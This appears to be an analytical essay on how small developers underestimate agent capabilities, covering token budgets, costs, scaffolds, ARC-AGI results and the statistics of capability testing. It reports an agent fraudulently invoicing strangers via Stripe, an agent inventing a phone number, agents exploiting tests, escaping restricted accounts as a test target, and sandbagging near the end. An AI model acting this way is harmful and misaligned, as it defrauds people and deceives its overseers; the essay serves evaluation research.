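Suppose a skilled person would need 6 hours to get out of the agent's restricted account. The agent may well fail at this in the trial, and the hobbyist may conclude that it can't get out. By the formula, the agent can reliably do 6-hour tasks with about 13.6 million tokens. At the app-business agent's rate, it would use that many in about an hour.

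This example uses the best models, and AISI's tasks were puzzles with a definite solution. The Last Ones is a more realistic case, an attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who capped runs at 10 million would have seen every model fail.

The mismatch matters only if the agent spends its tokens on one problem. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a computer that starts Claude Code five times a day to work on eight software projects. The roughly 750 sessions over five months are split among separate jobs, such as fixing failed tests and updating dependencies, and Holloran reviews the changes before merging them. A short trial may represent each of those jobs fairly well. It represents an agent much less well if the agent has a single open-ended goal, or if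 it keeps notes and returns to the same obstacle every hour.

Builders may also misjudge how long their agents run. In the coding records that *TraceLab* (2026) analyses, a few very long sessions dominate, so someone who looks at a typical session will underestimate the largest budgets.

### The price of a long run

A run of 100 million tokens costs less than it sounds, because most of the tokens are text the model has already processed. The agent resends its growing record with every request, and companies bill most of that record at a discounted rate for cached text. In *Omokage*, 840 agent sessions read 16.8 billion tokens, 98.2 percent of them from the cache, and wrote 180 million.

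Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens of input, $40 for output and $0.20 for text from the cache. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing new text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price. With the same mix of tokens as in *Omokage*, a run of 100 million would cost:

| Type of token | Millions | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
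| Input from the cache | 97.2 | $0.20 | $19 |
| New input | 1.8 | $10 | $18 |
| Output | 1.1 | $40 | $42 |
| Total | 100 | | about $80 |

The same run on Claude Opus 5.5, which is cheaper, would cost about $50. The estimate seems reasonable, since McFadyen and colleagues list a limit of roughly $80 per run for the original tests on The Last Ones. Most of the saving comes from the cache. If the hobbyist's scaffold didn't use the cache, the same run on Fable 5.2 would cost about $830.

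At the cached rate, the 2.5-million-token trial in the example costs about $2 and the 50-million-token run about $40. A hobbyist can afford $40, and may spend it by accident if she sets no limit.

The longest runs cost more. *What I Learned After Burning 3.3B Tokens on a Long Refactor*, by baarse, describes a coding job on OpenAI's Codex that read 3.3 billion tokens, nearly all from the cache. The same token usage would cost about $1,250 at Fable 5.2's prices.

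Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code, has some of the clearest examples of what such spending can buy. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251 and failed only one of 2,001 tests, though it may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. A run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. By contrast, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says software benchmarks usually limit spending to $1 to $10 per task, and runs last minutes or at most hours. The MirrorCode leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Using all the tokens would cost about $8,000 at the rate in the table.

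### Where longer runs stop helping

Several studies from the second half of 2026 found diminishing returns. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, and compared longer runs with fresh starts. The best of n independent attempts beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), because the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them. On the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings, this is a lead of

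400 × log₁₀(n/m)

so ten times as many attempts gain 400 points. At first, most agents improved faster than this as their budgets grew. Later they improved more slowly, although every agent was still getting better at 100 million tokens.

On one packing problem, the change came at 38 million tokens. Three runs sharing a budget of 100 million tokens beat a single long run by 264 points, which means they would win about 82 percent of comparisons. They also beat ten short runs by 355 points. The strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents in one contest that allowed a direct comparison over time.

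Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent settles on an approach early and then has trouble abandoning it. Other studies fit this explanation. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), the agent used about 14 million extra tokens on the hardest task but solved only one more problem, because it kept refining its initial strategy. In one test in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the agents repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, even after restarts and prompts to continue. A hobbyist's hourly schedule might avoid some of this by giving the agent a fresh start, unless the notes file leads each session back to the old approach.

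The slowdown may come later for stronger models. *Prime Agent* (2026) found that the stronger configurations kept improving over long runs on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, while others levelled off early. Liu and colleagues mostly tested models older than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic advertises as able to work on ambiguous problems for days.

Errors can also build up. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) considers whether reliability falls geometrically with the number of dependent steps. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a 50-step job succeeds 61 percent of the time and a 500-step job less than 1 percent. That calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake, which is too pessimistic for work it can test as it goes. But long software jobs remain difficult. The best agents solved fewer than 30 percent of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), where runs averaged 27.2 million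 tokens. In 13.8 percent of runs, the agent tried to exploit the test or its environment instead of doing the work as intended.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that higher token use did not bring higher success rates. This does not contradict AISI's results, because agents use more tokens on tasks that are hard for them. Runs that use many tokens can therefore fail more often, even if a higher token limit would help on any given task.

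Agents often get no clear feedback outside benchmarks. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300 and a computer, and were told to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours they used about $2,800 of computing and earned nothing. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time, one for more than 40 hours straight. Nobody could tell them whether a business plan was right, whereas AISI's study had graders who could judge an answer.

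AISI expects the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work, such as coding, hacking and mathematics. Escaping a restricted account is such a task, so a longer run is likely to help.

Long runs also put agents in situations that a short trial would not reach. One of the seven business agents, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its providers blocked them. It then sent invoices through the payment company Stripe instead, billing strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Sending an invoice is an ordinary ability, so the surprise was mainly that the agent would use it this way. But a ten-minute trial would probably have ended before the providers blocked any emails.

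## What small teams have built from other people's models

Most measurements of scaffolds and token budgets come from people comparing systems. Small teams have also broken public records with other people's models, sometimes with very little money. Their work is more direct evidence of what a hobbyist or startup can add to a model, and of whether builders know what they have added.

### Seven repeated layers

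In 2024 David Noel Ng reached first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, without training anything. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) describes two oddities that made him want to rearrange those layers. First, models from 2023 could answer questions written in Base64, an encoding that makes English unreadable. He guessed that the early layers translate any input into a common internal form, the middle layers reason in that form, and the late layers translate the result back. Second, a hobbyist had made a model called Goliath-120b by interleaving layers from two existing models. It worked even though some of its layers received the output of later layers, which never happens in training. Ng concluded that a model might reason better if it ran its middle layers twice.

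To find out which layers to repeat, Ng tested versions of the model that run layers 0 to j − 1, then jump back to layer i and continue to the last layer. An 80-layer model allows 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 choices of i and j. Running the full leaderboard tests on all of them would have taken years on the two gaming cards in his basement, so he used two quick tests. In one, the model had to solve 16 arithmetic problems, such as finding the cube root of a 14-digit number, without writing out any steps. In the other, it had to judge how strongly people in a social scene would feel various emotions. The best version repeated layers 45 to 51. Ng applied this change to a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B that someone else had published.

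On the model's page, *RYS-XLarge*, Ng also thanks a German institute for hardware that included four data-centre chips, but he says the search itself ran on the gaming cards.

He reports the results as percentages of the old scores. Converting them back to points makes the gains look more modest:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reported change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | +17.72% | 20.1 | 23.7 |
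| MATH Level 5 | Hard mathematics | +8.16% | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | +2.58% | 17.4 | 17.9 |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | +2.51% | 57.3 | 58.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge | +0.31% | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | −2.05% | 81.6 | 80.0 |
| Average | | +2.61% | 43.6 | 44.8 |

A gain of 1.1 points was enough for first place. Ng never looked at these six benchmarks during the search, so the improvement carried over to tasks he had not chosen. He waited about a month for the scores after uploading the model, and during that time anyone could download it, although he had not measured most of what it could do. This case nearly meets the three conditions, but Ng expected some general improvement, and the gain was small.

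Other people soon built on the method. When Ng wrote the model's page, the top four models on the leaderboard all used this method, and the highest-ranked was someone else's fine-tune of his model. *One Layer, +12%* describes how another hobbyist, with a single older gaming card, later tried 667 configurations of small models.

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), Ng tested whether his result was a fluke of one model. He searched for layers worth repeating in the newer Qwen3.5-27B, partly by training a predictor to rank two million candidates, and retested 397 of them on larger sets of questions. Repeating just layer 33 raised the emotion score by 0.094 and the arithmetic score by 0.018, on scales from 0 to 1. Repeating eight layers raised them by 0.101 and 0.028, but added eight times as much computation. The method still works on the newer model, but most of the benefit comes from the first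 added layer. Ng measured the newer model only on his own two kinds of question, so it is unclear whether the change would help an agent with a shell.

### Poetiq's record

Poetiq, a startup of six people, built a scaffold around a model without changing the model itself. The scaffold targeted ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find the puzzles fairly easy, but in early 2025 leading models scored under 5 percent.

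In December 2025 the foundation confirmed that Poetiq's system, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had solved 54 percent of a hidden set of problems. The best earlier system, Google's own Gemini 3 Deep Think, had solved 45 percent. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence*, Poetiq spent $30.57 per problem and Deep Think spent $77.16.

The scaffold has the model propose a solution, collects feedback on it, and has the model analyse the feedback and revise. It monitors its progress and stops when a solution looks good enough. This loop suits puzzles of this kind because the system can check a proposed rule against the worked examples.

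ARC Prize (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 31 percent at $0.81 per problem. Poetiq, a small outside team, used the same model to score 23 points higher, but paid about 38 times as much per problem. That was still a higher score than Google's own high-compute mode achieved, and for less money. Alfour was right, at least on this benchmark, that companies leave some of their models' ability unused.

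Poetiq adapted its system to Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 within hours of their release. A team with a finished scaffold can therefore have a much stronger agent on the day a model comes out, before outsiders have published many tests of the model.

Individuals had done similar things earlier. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* credits Jeremy Berman with scoring 29.4 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and Eric Pang with scoring 26 percent, both in September 2025. Pang's run cost $476. Both scaffolds had a model write many candidate rules, keep the best ones and improve them.

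### ARC-AGI-3 with and without better scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The agent sees a grid of colours and a list of legal moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares its number of moves with a human baseline. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, those two models scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent on hidden games. Later models did better, and some scaffolds have taken them close to 100 percent:

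| Model | ARC Prize's standard scaffold | Another scaffold | Who built the other scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% on public games, 7.8% on hidden ones | 95.4% on public games | A small research group with university partners |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% on hidden games | 99.95% on public games | Strands Agents, Amazon's open-source toolkit |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on hidden games | 99.9% on hidden games | ARC Prize, using OpenAI's own memory features |

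The GPT-6 Astra comparison is the only one that uses hidden games for both scores, and ARC Prize ran both tests. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the GPT-5.6 Sol result themselves in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. When the model scored below 80 percent on a game, they reran that game at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. That may have added a few points, but it can't account for a gain of 82.

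The Opus 5 comparison is weaker. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares a result on 25 games with the official 30 percent that The Decoder, a news site, reported when Opus 5 came out. The public set also has 25 games, so the two scores almost certainly come from different tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores suggest that the public games are easier.

Lone builders have matched these results on the public games. The community leaderboard lists Ryan Brown at 99.9 percent for $654 and Sergey Rodionov at 99 percent for $400. A team of three reached 100 percent for about $3,000. All three entries are self-reported, and because the games are public, a designer can build knowledge of them into the scaffold, on purpose or not. ARC Prize demonstrated something like this in April with an entry that put "maximum human intelligence" into the harness and scored 95.3 percent.

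A contest with hidden tasks gives better evidence about small teams. ARC Prize's annual competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, which rules out models that can only be used through an API. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part with 91.25 percent on private puzzles, compared with 24.03 percent for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 percent.

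*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 and 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboards. It uses an open-weight Qwen model with 176 billion parameters, compressed so that it could play the games on a single graphics card. Each agent tests guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves and records in files what it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices, none decisive on its own. That makes it hard to say how much came from the scaffold and how much from a better base model than last year's teams had.

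Controlled scaffold comparisons found gaps of up to 40 points. GPT-6 Astra's difference of 37 points is within that range, but those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 are far larger, largely because the standard scaffold limited the models' performance. According to The Decoder, it discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to keep working the game out again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says that the company was at first "puzzled" by the low score. It then turned on two options in its programming interface, one that retains the model's reasoning between moves and one that enables compaction.

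Memory made an even bigger difference at the low reasoning setting. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 17.5 percent in the standard scaffold and 98 percent with OpenAI's memory features.

A hobbyist's agent may be closer to the stronger setups than to the official one. The Strands scaffold gives the model a command line, a file with the current board and a log of past moves, and the model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. Someone who read that Opus 5 scores 30 percent might badly underestimate what an agent with a shell and a notes file could do. But such tools are not enough by themselves. OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that ARC Prize adapted to the games in May, had memory and could run code, but it scored 5.2 percent. The models of the time were weaker, which probably explains part of the difference.

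### When AI writes the scaffold

A builder no longer has to design any of this. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones in 72 runs. The weaker model had to answer questions from four benchmarks about what characters in a story believe, want or will do.

In each run, the stronger model worked inside a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor. It received instructions, a sample program for calling the weaker model, and 195 questions with answers. It wrote a scaffold, tested it on those questions, studied the errors and revised it, typically over about five rounds. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions.

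GPT-5.4-mini scored 49 percent without a scaffold. With an AI-written scaffold it averaged 76 percent over 57 runs, all of which beat the original score, and the best run reached 91 percent. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 62 percent without a scaffold, so on these questions adding a good scaffold raised the score more than switching to the larger model. A scaffold that people had designed for such questions scored slightly higher than the best of these runs, at 94 percent. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 17 to 22 points from scaffolds it wrote itself.

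Much of the improvement came from moving work out of the model and into ordinary code. Scaffolds that answered more questions by fixed rules tended to score better (a correlation of 0.72). On one benchmark, most answers depend on whether a character saw something change, and code could answer about 94 percent of the questions. In one run, code answered all 3,900 questions and got 88 percent right, an ability that testing GPT-5.4-mini by itself would not have revealed.

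The person in this process needs to understand very little. The scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote averaged between 500 and 1,300 lines, depending on the settings, and someone could use one after reading only its score. Suppose the hobbyist asks a coding agent to make her server agent better at repairs, sees the success rate double and keeps the new code. She has measured the repairs, but she may not know that the code now also retries failed commands from a second account with more permissions. This example is hypothetical, and Qian and colleagues did not look for abilities beyond the four benchmarks. But a builder can easily meet the second condition this way, because someone who has not read the code may have no belief about what else it does.

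Stronger models gained less. With the same five builders, GPT-5.4-mini rose by 26 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose by 11, from 76 to 87 percent. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that already gets 76 percent right has only 24 points left to gain. As a share of the available room, the gains are similar:

GPT-5.4-mini: 26.2 / 51.2 ≈ 51 percent

Gemini 3.5 Flash: 11.0 / 23.9 ≈ 46 percent

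Nearly all of Gemini's average gain, however, came from the one benchmark that code could mostly solve. The scaffold made Gemini worse in 9 of 20 pairings of builder and benchmark, but never made GPT-5.4-mini worse. The added rules and prompts probably interfered with answers Gemini would have got right. A hobbyist who rents a leading model is therefore likely to gain little from an AI-written scaffold on tasks the model already does well. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a scaffold can still help a lot on tasks the model does badly.

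### Altered models and their training compute

Ng altered an open-weight model and ended up with something far better than its origins would suggest. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They collected public leaderboard scores for about 5,000 models, mostly fine-tuned versions of a few dozen base models, and tested about 2,400 more. They used the same six benchmarks on which Ng's model competed.

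For each benchmark, they estimated a limit that 98 percent of models stay below, given the computing that went into training the base model:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The limit starts near y₀ for small models and levels off at y₀ + L for large ones. For a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of GPT-4's total, the limit is 83 percent on IFEval and 54 percent on the hardest MATH problems.

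Zhang and colleagues then checked whether limits fitted to older models held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the limit stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 98%. The limits also held for most of the 2,400 extra models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The main exception was mathematics, where the limit kept rising, mostly for models trained with a lot of compute.

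An altered version of the very small Llama 3.2 1B scored 83 percent on BBH and 48 percent on MATH, while the next-best models with the same base scored 36 and 8. Its name includes the word "Benchmaxx", and its high scores seem most likely to come from training on the test questions, though Zhang and colleagues did not check. They point out that when a technique works, other people usually reproduce it, as happened with Ng's.

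This is fairly strong evidence that fine-tuning rarely takes a model far beyond what others have already achieved with similar training compute. It is weaker evidence about whether the result surprises the person who did the fine-tuning. Most models perform well below the best results for their training compute, so a builder can greatly improve one, and misjudge it, without approaching those results. The further training that turns a raw model into a finished one brought large gains on IFEval and MATH but small ones on MMLU-Pro. A builder who fine-tunes a raw model is therefore more likely to be surprised by its mathematics than by its general knowledge. The tests used no agent scaffolds, so the limits do not apply to a fine-tuned model with a shell and a large token budget.

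### Gains that nobody measured

The largest gains are also the narrowest. ARC Prize describes the scaffolds of 2025, including Poetiq's, as specific to their domain, and thinks the models may have seen many similar puzzles in training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the benchmark's colour names correctly, although the prompt had not mentioned colours. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not treat even a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. Ng's change is the broadest improvement of the group because it helped on five benchmarks he had not looked at, but it added only 1.1 points.

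All these builders measured what their systems could do, which is why their results are known. Poetiq knew that its system could solve ARC puzzles, so the case fails the second condition and does not count. Cases that would count are much harder to find, because abilities that nobody notices don't appear on leaderboards. If builders measure a share d of the abilities they add, there are (1 − d)/d unmeasured abilities for each measured one, or nine if d is 0.1.

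The formula assumes that unmeasured abilities are as easy to achieve as measured ones, which is doubtful for results like Poetiq's. People mostly measure what they are trying to improve, and improving it is hard. In ARC Prize's 2025 contest, 1,455 teams tried to solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles under tight computing limits, and only three scored above 10 percent. A startup that had never thought about such puzzles would be very unlikely to build a record-breaking solver.

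Gains that take no effort are easier to miss. OpenAI tripled a score by using two settings that any of its customers can turn on. A startup might turn them on only so that its customer-service agent remembers earlier messages. The agent would probably also become much better at working out unfamiliar systems by trial and error, and nobody at the company would have a reason to test for that.

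## What a small developer can test, and at what cost

To test seriously what else its customer-service agent could do, the startup would need a list of abilities to look for, tasks that would reveal them, and a safe place to run the agent. It would have to make a real effort to get the agent's best performance, with enough runs for repeated failure to be evidence that the agent lacks an ability, and someone would have to read the results. Specialist groups such as METR pay for all of this. A small developer can get some of it free and skip some of it, but can rarely afford enough runs to rule out an uncommon ability.

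### What a serious test needs

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that evaluators can only test for abilities they think of. The paper is concerned with the most advanced models, whose training is so unlike human learning that they may be good at things no person would think to check. The hobbyist with the server agent has an easier job, because she only needs to list abilities that would change what she does. She can start from what the agent has access to, which is a shell, a network connection and a restricted account. Her list might then include getting out of the account, reading saved passwords and logging in to other machines in the house. Writing the list takes only her time, but it will omit anything that depends on access she has forgotten she gave.

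Test tasks can be very expensive. METR paid professionals to attempt its tasks so that it could measure how long each one takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that METR still had too few long tasks and asked why it did not buy more. One commenter replied that timing people on two of METR's task sets had already taken several researcher-years. A METR employee added that money is not the only obstacle. New models had partly solved MirrorCode while METR and Epoch AI were still building it.

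The hobbyist doesn't need human timings, since she only has to know whether her agent succeeds. She could put a random string in a file outside the restricted account and ask the agent to report it. A short program can then check the answer. Tasks without a checkable answer take much more work to test. Teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* spent months collecting and labelling data in fields where no public examples existed.

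*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-documented example of the work and money needed to set up a safe environment. The researchers asked an agent, built from OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6, to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent worked on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, and had its own email and developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of work and $50 of model use. Two dry runs then exposed several faults in the setup.

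The test cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of that on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest on checking for ten days whether Apple had approved it. Anthropic spent about $20,000 testing whether agents could write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues found that the reported costs of such tests range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relation to how hard the task was.

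Elicitation takes skilled labour. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its 2025 paper, and less on the others. Without this step, a test can badly understate what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite a benchmark of memory faults in software where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the faults. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

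Small weaknesses in a test can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor consider nine features of a test, such as the choice of model, the tools and the reasoning setting. If each one preserves 90 percent of what the best setup would achieve, and their effects are independent, the test shows

0.9⁹ ≈ 39 percent

of the full performance. They acknowledge that real features interact, and that a strong one can partly make up for a weak one.

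The hobbyist can avoid most of the cost of elicitation by testing the agent exactly as she will use it, since the first of the three conditions concerns the agent as built. She needs extra tuning mainly where the agent refuses a task or gives up early. Her results apply only until she changes the model, the tools or the budget. She should also test with the same time limit she will use in practice, because *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, found that the limit can affect how well an agent does even when the agent never reaches it.

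According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a full evaluation involves running each task six times, for about 1,000 runs per model. This should take a day, but usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or the tasks need fixing. For everything in its 2025 paper, including early experiments, METR used the equivalent of roughly 50,000 hours on an H100 chip to run the models, or about $100,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

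Someone also has to spend time checking the results. In a small METR experiment on fixes to its own software, the people who maintained the code took an average of 3.5 minutes to score each attempt. Outside contractors took 8 minutes, and their scores agreed with one another much less. The hobbyist has the same advantage as METR's maintainers because she knows her own server well.

However, a developer who scores only the result can miss how the agent reached it. In Kapoor and colleagues' test, the agent invented a phone number when Apple's form asked for one. Apple approved the app, and the researchers noticed the invented number only when they read the logs. They warn that the logs of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, and that even an automated search may not find everything important in them.

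### What a clean result shows

A few simple formulas show how strong the evidence from repeated failures is. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent succeeds at a task 2 percent of the time, a developer who runs 20 trials will probably miss the ability, because all 20 will fail about 67 percent of the time. If users then have the agent attempt the task 500 times, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, with a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent.

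The formula also works backwards. After n failures and no successes, the highest success rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 clean trials this is 13.9 percent. When n is large, p_max is close to 3/n, which is easier to remember. To rule out a success rate of p at the same confidence level, a developer needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

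clean trials, rounded up.

| True success rate | Chance that 20 trials show nothing | Chance of at least one success in 500 uses | Clean trials needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | over 99.99% | 29 |
| 2% | 67% | over 99.99% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 99.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 39% | 2,995 |

What the developer should believe after a clean result also depends on what she believed before. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her agent succeeds 2 percent of the time and that it cannot do the task at all. After 20 clean trials, the probability that it has the ability is

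0.668 / (0.668 + 1) ≈ 40 percent

so the trials have barely changed her mind. After 149 clean trials it is about 5 percent.

METR's six runs per task would be far too few to rule out success on a particular task, since a model that fails all six could plausibly still have a success rate of up to 39 percent. Six runs are enough for METR because it measures an average over many tasks.

The assumption that every attempt has the same chance of success also fails in real runs. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating one task may therefore be a poor way to learn about similar tasks. Suppose the hobbyist's agent can always get out of 2 percent of the account setups it might meet, and never out of the others. Testing one setup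 20 times gives her a 98 percent chance of missing the ability, while testing 20 different setups once each lowers that chance to 67 percent.

### What one person can afford

The software for such tests is free. AISI publishes Inspect, an open-source program for running evaluations, along with a collection of ready-made benchmarks. For GAIA, the collection includes the questions, a working ReAct agent and the official scoring. Inspect can also run the agent's commands in a sandbox, which should keep them from affecting the rest of the computer.

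One independent researcher, Starace, used these tools to compare three scaffolds. The token costs listed for each pairing of model and scaffold add up to about $2,000 for 6,255 planned runs, or 32 cents each, excluding pilot runs and some charges that the logs did not record. A developer testing only one agent would have paid much less, since running the 86 harder questions three times cost between $30 and $192, depending on the model and scaffold.

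The budget still limited the study and was one reason Starace left reasoning mode off. The Anthropic account ran out of credit twice, and Anthropic's servers rejected 1,446 requests before Starace added credit and resumed the runs. Starace also had to patch Inspect and Anthropic's programming library. Starace never submitted results for GAIA's secret test questions, which would have helped show whether the models had memorised the public ones. A hobbyist can expect similar trouble and may find it harder to fix.

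A good score on GAIA would not tell the hobbyist whether her agent can get out of its account. For that she needs her own tasks and many more runs of each. Suppose she lists 20 abilities and wants to rule out a 2 percent success rate for each. If the agent has none of them, she needs 20 × 149 = 2,980 runs. Their cost depends mainly on how long each run is:

| Type of run | Cost per run | Cost of 2,980 runs |
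|---|---|---|
| A short research task, at Starace's average | $0.32 | about $950 |
| 2.5 million tokens, mostly cached | $2 | about $6,000 |
| 50 million tokens, mostly cached | $40 | about $119,000 |

Scoring the runs by hand at 3.5 minutes each would take another 174 hours, so she would want a program to do it. The cheap runs are the least informative, because an ability that needs 20 million tokens will almost never appear in a run of 2.5 million. Ruling out a single ability would cost tens of thousands of dollars for tasks like those in *OWE-Bench*, which take hundreds of millions of tokens to solve.

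She can save a lot by testing less. Testing three abilities at 2.5 million tokens per run would cost about $900, and scoring every run herself would take 26 hours. If the agent has an ability, she may find out early, because one clear success is enough to show it and she can then stop. At a success rate of 10 percent, she would need ten runs on average to see the first success.

At these prices, a determined hobbyist could run a useful test. She could find most of the abilities her agent shows often, on tasks she thought of and at budgets she can afford, but she could not rule out abilities that need long runs or rarely succeed.

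### How professionals test in practice

Even the better-funded teams that small developers could learn from often test lightly. *Measuring Agents in Production* draws on interviews, held between April and November 2025, with 20 teams that had agents in use or in trials. Fifteen had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with expected answers) and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring, and comparisons between two versions of the agent in live use. In the accompanying survey, 26 percent of respondents said they had nothing meaningful to compare their agent with.

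Many of these teams limit their agents' permissions, which reduces the need to know everything the agents are capable of. In the survey, 68 percent of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. One company's agent can read production systems but not change them, so engineers review its bug reports and make any changes themselves. This is a sensible way to handle unknown abilities, because an agent that can't write to a database can't delete it, however capable its model is. But the hobbyist's agent runs every hour with shell access and nobody watching, so she lacks this protection unless she adds limits herself.

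Agent makers publish little about safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used or otherwise prominent agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than on the model inside it. Nine had published capability benchmark scores, which also help to sell a product.

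Some companies have probably run tests that they did not publish. Staufer and colleagues gave every company four weeks to correct its entries in the index, but received substantive comments about only four agents. The index mostly covers the products of large companies and very popular open-source projects. Small developers have less money for testing and are under less pressure to report it, so they probably publish even less.

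Trained researchers also tend to test weak AI models. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit first covered 4,766 academic papers, and a September 2026 version covers 18,574. It compares the models in each paper with the best public model at the time of the test, on an Epoch AI index where GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag is growing by about 4 points a year.

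The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full stated when the tests took place, and the audit had to estimate the other dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Either the estimated dates exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report their methods carefully also choose newer models. Even a gap of 3.52 points means the typical paper tested a model weaker than the best one available.

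The hobbyist may do better than the academics in this respect, since she tests the model she uses and doesn't have to wait for a journal. But the academics had training in research methods and reviewers to check their work, and most of them still left out basic details of the test. People who build agents in their spare time are unlikely to be more careful.

### Models that underperform on purpose

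The calculations so far assume that the agent is trying to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The formula for p_max would then be useless, because it bounds only the success rate under test. If the agent always fails when it detects a test and succeeds half the time otherwise, a thousand clean trials would falsely reassure the hobbyist.

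Researchers study this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then trying to bring out the ability without the password. Better prompts can recover much of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but programming ability is harder to recover. When the original training was designed to make the hidden ability hard to bring out, prompts failed on programming tasks and further training worked best.

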